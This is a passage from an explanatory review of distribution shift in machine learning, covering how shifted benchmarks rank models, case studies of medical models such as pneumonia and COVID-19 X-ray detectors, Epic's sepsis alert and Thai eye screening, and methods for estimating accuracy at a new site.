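| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT did well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS, so a developer who tested only on MNLI would wrongly think it had learned the task well. OPT scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so which model looks better depends on which of these two datasets is used.

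The lack of a pattern in the partial correlations is weaker evidence. OPT was close to guessing on three of the seven tests, so its residuals there are mostly noise and can't correlate reliably with anything, although the largest OLMo2 model was above chance on all seven. More importantly, the study compares checkpoints of the same training run. It shows that a checkpoint that happens to do well on one test may not do well on another, but it doesn't test whether a training method that helps with one shift also helps with others. Boglioni and colleagues add that they studied only one task and no models much above 30 billion parameters, and that they couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Both model families are also far behind current ones.

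### When test rankings match known weaknesses

If two shifted tests rank models differently, a developer needs a way to decide which to believe. Štefánik and colleagues used models' reliance on known shortcuts as the standard. They tested popular question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, along with some models of their own. For each of five shortcuts, such as picking an answer near words from the question, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. The relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second measures how much a model relies on the shortcut.

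They then checked whether ranking the models by accuracy on each dataset gave the same order as ranking them by how little they relied on shortcuts. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if half of the pairs are.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Kendall's τ with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
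| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Ranking models on TriviaQA put about nine pairs of models in ten in the right order, while ranking them on NaturalQuestions did little better than chance. Averaging over all the shifted sets gave a τ of 0.76, no better than the best single sets, so adding more tests doesn't help if some of them measure something else. A high overall correlation also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is a good choice. NewsQA had a τ of 0.75, but the model that came first on it relied on shortcuts more than the model that came first on SQuAD itself.

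It is also hard to tell from a dataset's contents whether it will make a useful test. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions did badly as tests because their passages have unusual formatting, so a model's score depends partly on how well it handles the format. The comparison covers only a few models, and only already known shortcuts.

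### What predicts accuracy on an unseen shift

Wenzel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks pretrained on ImageNet and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets from ten tasks. They asked which measurements best predicted OOD accuracy.

Among measurements that need only in-distribution (ID) data, plain accuracy best predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Accuracy on artificially corrupted or adversarial images also correlated with OOD accuracy, but added little after controlling for ID accuracy. Scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 predicted how a network would handle a shift in its new task no better than plain ImageNet accuracy did. A developer who plans to fine-tune a network on tissue slides therefore learns little from its ImageNet-Sketch score.

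The best overall predictor of a model's accuracy on a shifted dataset was its accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task. For a network fine-tuned on the sketches in PACS, for example, average accuracy on cartoons and paintings helps predict accuracy on photographs. Accuracy on the other shifted datasets still added information after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

That result seems to conflict with the irregular correlations that Boglioni and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Wenzel and colleagues compared many different networks, and averaged their predictors over several datasets and their results over many tasks. A relation that holds on average can still fail for a particular pair of datasets, as it did for some of theirs. In some pairs, OOD accuracy rose steadily with ID accuracy. In others, networks with nearly identical ID accuracy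 had very different OOD accuracy, every network failed on the new data, or there was no clear trend. They never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, though Teney and colleagues later showed that a comparison across many networks can easily miss such a decline.

### Choosing a second and third test set

The best place to start is a list of the differences the developer expects in use. Suppose a company is building a phone app that names household objects for users in Kenya and Nigeria, and already has an ImageNet score. ImageNetV2 would be a poor second test, because ImageNet accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (R² 0.99) and the two sets of photographs don't differ in the ways that matter here. GeoDE's African images would be better, since they show the right kind of object in the right region. But GeoDE's contributors all have internet access, so DollarStreet's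 pictures from low-income African homes would make a useful third test.

The test should also measure the same kind of prediction that the task requires. The company should write its own list of acceptable answers for each picture instead of relying on pairs like "cutlery" and "wooden spoon". Mahbub and Biswas give a medical example of the same problem. Their score, computed over 14 chest conditions, ranked 44 X-ray models well on three outside collections, with correlations of about 0.85. The correlation was 0.31 on a collection labelled only for pneumonia, and it rose to 0.66 when they computed the score from the models' pneumonia outputs alone.

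Before relying on a test, the developer can run a few existing models on it. If they all score close to chance or close to 100%, the test can't separate them. If their residuals after removing ID accuracy match those on a test already in use, the new test adds little. It also helps to count independent sources as well as pictures, because twenty pictures from one kitchen are much weaker evidence than twenty from different kitchens. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) reports that the DollarStreet release it used covers only 289 households, with many images from each.

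Developers should choose the tests before they see any results and report all of them. Otherwise they can easily report only the one that shows a gain. If the tests disagree, an unweighted average can favour the model that is worse for users. Suppose a new method gains five points on pictures taken in dim light and loses one point on daylight pictures, for an average gain of two points. If only a tenth of the users' pictures are dim, the method lowers their accuracy by 0.4 points (0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4).

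## What happened when models were put to use

Even well-chosen tests only predict how a model will perform in use. The best evidence of actual performance comes from medicine, where hospitals keep detailed records and outsiders sometimes check developers' figures. In a retrospective external validation, researchers run a finished model on stored records from a site not involved in building it, so its output can't affect patients' care. In live use, the model scores patients as they arrive and staff see the results.

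When a model gives disappointing results at a new hospital, unfamiliar images or patients are only one possible cause. The developer may have trained it on a poor label, or let it use information that arrives too late to be useful. The disease may be rarer at the new site, or the model may be accurate but fit poorly into the clinic's workflow.

Most of the studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

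### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran a retrospective study with 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on X-rays of other patients from those hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the networks' AUCs.

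| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On the Mount Sinai images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On the NIH images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 lower than the NIH one. Each comparison uses a single test set, so harder images can't explain these differences. The way the images were labelled might explain some of them. Both hospitals' labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Mount Sinai's software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

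The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is at least as good as its scores within the two hospitals, 0.733 and 0.805. Its score of 0.931 on the pooled test is misleading because it makes this network appear to lose the most in Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule based only on the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, would therefore do well on the pooled test. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. If ties count as half, the rule's AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A network can easily learn this rule. Another network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly because of the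 metal markers that technicians use to show left and right.

The researchers tested whether networks exploit such differences by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia rate at NIH (%) | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
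|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on the pooled test and the lower it scored in Indiana. Balancing the training data gave the lowest score on the pooled test and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, however, because the data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest scores (0.732 and 0.641) overlap.

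Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department.

### When the disease is rarer

Suppose a model catches 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, also depends on the share p of patients who are ill:

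positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If 300 of 1,000 patients at one hospital are ill, the model raises 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of its alarms are right. If only 30 of 1,000 are ill at a second hospital, it raises 27 correct alarms and 97 false ones, so 22% are right. The model's AUC is the same at both hospitals because it distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well.

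In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai network's threshold to catch 95% of cases. At that threshold, 48% of its alarms were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Its specificity also fell, from 43% to about 18%. But even if specificity had stayed at 43%, the lower rate of pneumonia at NIH would have reduced the share of correct alarms to about 2%, so that lower rate accounts for nearly all of the drop. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can do this calculation before it installs a model.

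### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar detectors and tested them retrospectively on images from other hospitals. For one detector, they took the negative images from NIH and the positive ones from a collection of about 400 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, so any systematic difference between the two sources also separated positive from negative images.

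This detector's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. A second detector, trained on the Spanish images, scored 0.995 on that data and 0.70 on the first dataset. The researchers had expected the second detector to do better, because its positive and negative images came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the gap came from a difference in the labels rather than the images. Doctors tend to publish X-rays with visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models had the same gap.

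DeGrave and colleagues also edited images to see what the detector used. In one case, they gave a negative X-ray the left-or-right marker from a positive one. They reported that the detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This was only one pair of images, but maps of the regions that most influenced the detector also often highlighted such markers.

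Distribution shift and shortcuts are therefore the best explanation for the drop. Some shortcuts probably still worked at the new hospitals, so the external test could not expose them. For example, if men were more likely to test positive in both the training data and the new hospitals, a network that recognised a patient's sex would score better on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. The drop suggests that about half of the first detector's advantage over guessing depended on its training sources, but nobody measured how much of the rest came from signs of disease.

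Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested for specific ones and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection compiled by computer scientists. It found none of the shortcuts it tested for in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those could still contain others, such as the markers.

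A detector can also do worse on later patients at the hospital where it was developed. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The period covered by the second set ended 11 months later than the first, but the two periods overlap, so the passage of time may not be the only cause of the drop.

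### Models that are equal on the ordinary test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another reason why a good test score may not carry over to deployment. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the model predicts

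f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Every value of w gives the same predictions on the training data and on an ordinary test set. At a new hospital, a different device reads x₂ too high by δ. This makes the prediction wrong by (1 − w)·δ, which is zero when w = 1 and the full δ when w = 0. The training data can't show which value is better, so the choice depends on details such as the random numbers used to start training.

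In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks to grade diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs were nearly the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The tissue-slide models Miller and colleagues tested at a new hospital were a more extreme case.

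In underspecification, the training data favour no particular rule, whereas in shortcut learning they favour the wrong one. A developer can therefore follow good practice and still release one of the worse models by chance. Training several copies of a model and comparing them on a few images from an unfamiliar scanner would at least reveal the risk. If a paper tests only one copy on new equipment, its result may be unusually good or bad by chance.

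### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model retrospectively on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and about 12% of those alerts were right. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly.

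The model probably fell short mainly because of how Epic had defined sepsis, rather than because Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's data. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a definition of little value to hospitals or patients.

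In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model depended on what clinicians already knew. They scored its predictions in three ways, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Predictions included | AUC | Alerts that were right (%) | Sepsis cases flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16 | 79 |
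| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8 | 38 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5 | 20 |

The patients, the hospital and the model are the same in every row, so distribution shift can't explain the differences. The likely cause is leaked information. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so an alert at that point gave them little new information.

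The scoring method may partly explain the AUC below 0.5, which would normally mean that the model ranks patients worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which tends to be higher when a patient has more scores. A patient with sepsis may have only a few hours of scores before treatment, while one without it may have several days' worth. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier outside tests of this model. Some of that range therefore comes from how researchers scored the model rather than from differences between hospitals.

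### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when the company developed the first version (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

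In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version in live use across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients. At each site, they set the threshold so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

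| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis (%) | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity (%) | 83 | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |

The old version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version beat it at all four sites. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so leaked information no longer explains most of its performance. This is progress in actual use, but Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data together, and all the sites had adjusted the model locally. The study therefore can't show which change helped or how well the model would perform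 without local adjustment.

A hospital that installs the model with another hospital's threshold may miss more cases. Michigan, for example, needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and would catch fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis. If MetroHealth had the same specificity but Oregon's rate of sepsis, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

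The evaluation has some gaps. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Their definition of sepsis also required a clinician to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so untreated cases counted as healthy. Alerts from the new version could have prompted those orders and made the model look more accurate, although the rate of sepsis did not change after its introduction. The results also still depend on the scoring method. At Michigan, 13% of flagged visits involved sepsis, but only 2% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of its onset.

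AUC also doesn't measure whether patients benefit. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of an Epic sepsis alert in MetroHealth's emergency department. The trial was published before Epic released the second version of its model, so the alert must have used the first. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care. The model therefore seems to have helped in Cleveland despite doing poorly in Michigan. Differences in patients and department, and the involvement of a pharmacist, may all have contributed.

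### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only around 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and send the pictures away. A result can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that can check the photographs and give a result within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on visits to 11 clinics that were using the system, where researchers watched nurses at work and interviewed them.

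Google's system was built to reject poor images rather than risk a wrong result. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it rejected more than a fifth of all images, because nurses were working quickly and often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

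The harm came partly from distribution shift, since the images differed from the high-quality ones used in training, but mostly from the workflow. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person. This system did so, but nobody had planned for how often it would happen or who would deal with it. A retrospective test that contains only gradable images can't reveal this problem. The researchers then changed the procedure so that an eye specialist reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

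Google's system is also one of the better-documented successes. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it prospectively on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. Retinal specialists checked every image as a precaution, and a separate panel of specialists provided the reference diagnosis. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while the specialists who checked the images caught 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both.

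These results show that a network can match specialists in ordinary clinics. The study had no comparison group without the system, so it doesn't show whether fewer people went blind. Accuracy also doesn't measure the full burden on patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of them to a specialist, for reasons that included low vision and ungradable images as well as retinal disease.

### From benchmark to clinic

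None of these field studies tested whether a method's gain on a shifted benchmark carries over to deployment. To test this, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with ERM and one with the new method, and compare them on the same incoming patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues came closest by running two versions of a model side by side, but those versions differed in several ways and neither came from a domain generalisation benchmark. Some methods, such as those behind the better tissue-slide models that Teney and colleagues mention, have helped at unfamiliar hospitals, but only in tests on stored images.

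Even basic field tests are uncommon. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues say that prospective studies of eye-screening systems are scarce. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models for COVID-19, although many papers had reported high accuracy.

The published cases may also misrepresent how often models fail. Researchers have more reason to investigate a widely used product if they suspect a problem, and a finding that hundreds of hospitals rely on a poor model attracts more attention than a finding that the model works as advertised, so failures are more likely to be published. But failures can also go unreported, because developers can choose which trials to run and report, and a hospital that switches off a disappointing model may never write about it. Less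 is known about small hospitals because large teaching hospitals have more staff who can run such studies.

We can't tell from these studies which bias is stronger. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. To estimate how often such a model works, researchers would have to pick hospitals at random from all those using it, before anyone knew the results, and publish the results from each hospital they picked.

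## Using local data and monitoring after release

The most direct way for a hospital to find out how well a model will work on its own patients is to run it on a random sample of local cases, ask experts to label them, and count the errors. This works for any kind of shift, and it provides information that the hospital can't get from the field studies.

### What 200 labelled cases can show

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 randomly chosen cases right, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), about 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. This result is enough to reject a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy but not a claim of 84%.

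A sample of 200 local cases will reliably reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If a model was 85% accurate where it was developed, the sample will show a statistically significant drop more than nine times in ten if its true accuracy at the new site is 75%, but only about half the time if it is 80%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many labelled cases.

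Results for groups are much less certain. If 20 of the 200 patients belong to one group and the model is right about 16 of them, its true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Rare conditions cause the same problem. In the 2021 Michigan study, about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so 200 random stays would include only about 13 cases, too few to reliably estimate what share of cases a model catches. The hospital would need a separate sample of patients with confirmed sepsis.

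A small sample is more useful for comparing two models if both run on the same cases. Suppose model A alone is right on 18 of the 200 cases and model B alone is right on six. Model A's accuracy is then six percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about ±4.7 points. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 200, the interval would be about ±8 points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

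*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a stricter requirement, in which the model gives a list of possible labels that must contain the right one with a stated probability in every class. If the shift can take any form, local labels can establish that probability, but labelled source data and unlabelled local inputs can't. The number of local labels needed per class grows in proportion to log(K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the error the tester will accept.

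### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Labels may be slow or expensive to obtain, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled local cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps.

1. Run the model on labelled validation data from the original source and record its confidence in each answer.
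2. Find the threshold at which the share of validation cases with lower confidence equals the model's error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled local cases. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of validation cases, and its confidence is below 0.62 on 10% of all validation cases. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 23% of cases at a new hospital, average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates its accuracy there at 77%.

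On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 points when the model's average confidence was used as the estimate. ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as breeds of dog that were missing from the training data. On four datasets with this kind of shift, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. ATC assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way after the shift as before it, so it will overestimate accuracy if the model is confidently wrong about the new breeds.

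### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used several networks instead of one. They had noticed that when accuracy on the line holds, the agreement between pairs of networks usually follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, which makes an estimate possible:

1. For every pair of networks, find the share of cases on which they give the same answer, both on the original data and on the new data.
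2. Fit a line on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + b.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line.
4. Put a network's original accuracy into the same equation to estimate its new accuracy.

For example, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a network that was 90% accurate on the original data should be about 80% accurate on the new data. A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table gives that version's average error in points, alongside ATC's in the same tests.

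| Shifted test set | R² of the agreement line | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The third step is an advantage because users can see that the lines for the camera traps and tissue slides are weak, and so know not to trust those estimates. But an estimate can be wrong even when the line is strong. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line fitted almost perfectly, but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line, and the estimate was off by nearly four points. The slopes also differ for models other than neural networks.

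Agreement between models can't reveal mistakes they all share. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the same problem within single models. They asked language models several variants of each financial question, and a model gave the same wrong answer every time for some questions.

### Broader tests and newer methods

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models, with 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Some of the results for ATC and the agreement method were:

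| Shifted test set | ATC | Agreement method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Someone who used agreement to choose a model for the new hospital in Camelyon17 would tend to pick one of the worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures on worst groups. In one dataset of faces, most blond people in the training pictures are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which were the most common tests in earlier papers.

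*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, one of the newest methods for estimating performance. Models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each class, then combines three estimates. Across three image classification tasks, including one using photographs of skin lesions from other institutions, its average error in estimating accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For sensitivity, the error was 15.8 points, compared with 19.4. The developers chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure, so the gain may be smaller on a new task.

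A small number of local labels would match this performance. For a model that is 80% accurate, about 110 randomly chosen labelled cases also estimate accuracy with an average error of 3.1 points. Six labelled cases of each class would estimate sensitivity about as well as MOVAL. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful when labels will arrive late, or when a company has thousands of sites and must decide which to check first.

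### Why no estimate works for every shift

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever an X-ray shows a certain shadow. Where the developer trained it, half the patients were ill. The shadow appeared in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the model was right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, 36% of X-rays show the shadow. At least two things could explain this change.

- Under covariate shift, a shadow means what it did before. As in the training data, 75% of patients with a shadow are ill and 87.5% of those without one are healthy. The model's accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%.
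- Under label shift, the disease is rarer but looks the same. Only 10% of patients can then be ill, and the model's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72%.

The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only them and the training data must give the same estimate for both. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift, the source data and the target inputs together determine P(y | x) at the target. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most label-free methods assume that P(y | x) has not changed. In the example, they would estimate 83% even if the true accuracy were 72%. A sample of 200 labelled patients would usually show which figure was right.

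### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

Unlabelled cases are more useful when the tester also has some local labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combined 20 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones. They ran several classifiers on all the cases and modelled how the classifiers' scores were distributed within each true class. They then calculated how probable each label was for each unlabelled case, and used those probabilities to estimate the classifiers' accuracy.

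Across five tasks, including predictions from hospital records, the method's estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. The next best method was off by 3.4 points, and using 20 labels alone would leave an error of about seven points for a model that is 80% accurate. The method also improved estimates for patients grouped by age, sex and race. The error from using labels alone was 5.6 times as large as the method's error with 20 labels, but only 1.6 times as large with 100.

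The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution. A hospital can ensure this by randomly choosing which of its own patients to label, but it can't use labelled cases from the developer's hospital instead.

### Retraining the last layer

Local labels can also improve the model. A neural network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers compute into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks which rely on a spurious feature have often learned the right features too, but give them too little weight.

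In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but the same network scored 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on grey, although its worst-group accuracy on the original pictures was 38.4%.

One remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, using a small held-out set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression, and it matched or beat the best existing methods on benchmarks with spurious correlations. It can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In one test, an easily recognised handwritten digit predicted the label perfectly during training, and retraining could not fully recover the harder distinction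 between cars and trucks.

Richards and colleagues tried the method on household photographs from around the world. They retrained the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training photographs, then tested the model on DollarStreet and GeoDE.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet accuracy (%) | 23.5 | 76.8 |
| DollarStreet gap between regions (points) | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| GeoDE accuracy (%) | 65.4 | 77.0 |
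| GeoDE gap between regions (points) | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The regional gap shrank by 68% on DollarStreet and 66% on GeoDE, although Richards and colleagues describe both as more than two-thirds. Some of the DollarStreet improvement must come from learning the dataset's class names. The GeoDE result is stronger evidence of better generalisation because the retraining used no GeoDE pictures. These were early experiments on a single network.

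### Local labels compared with methods that use none

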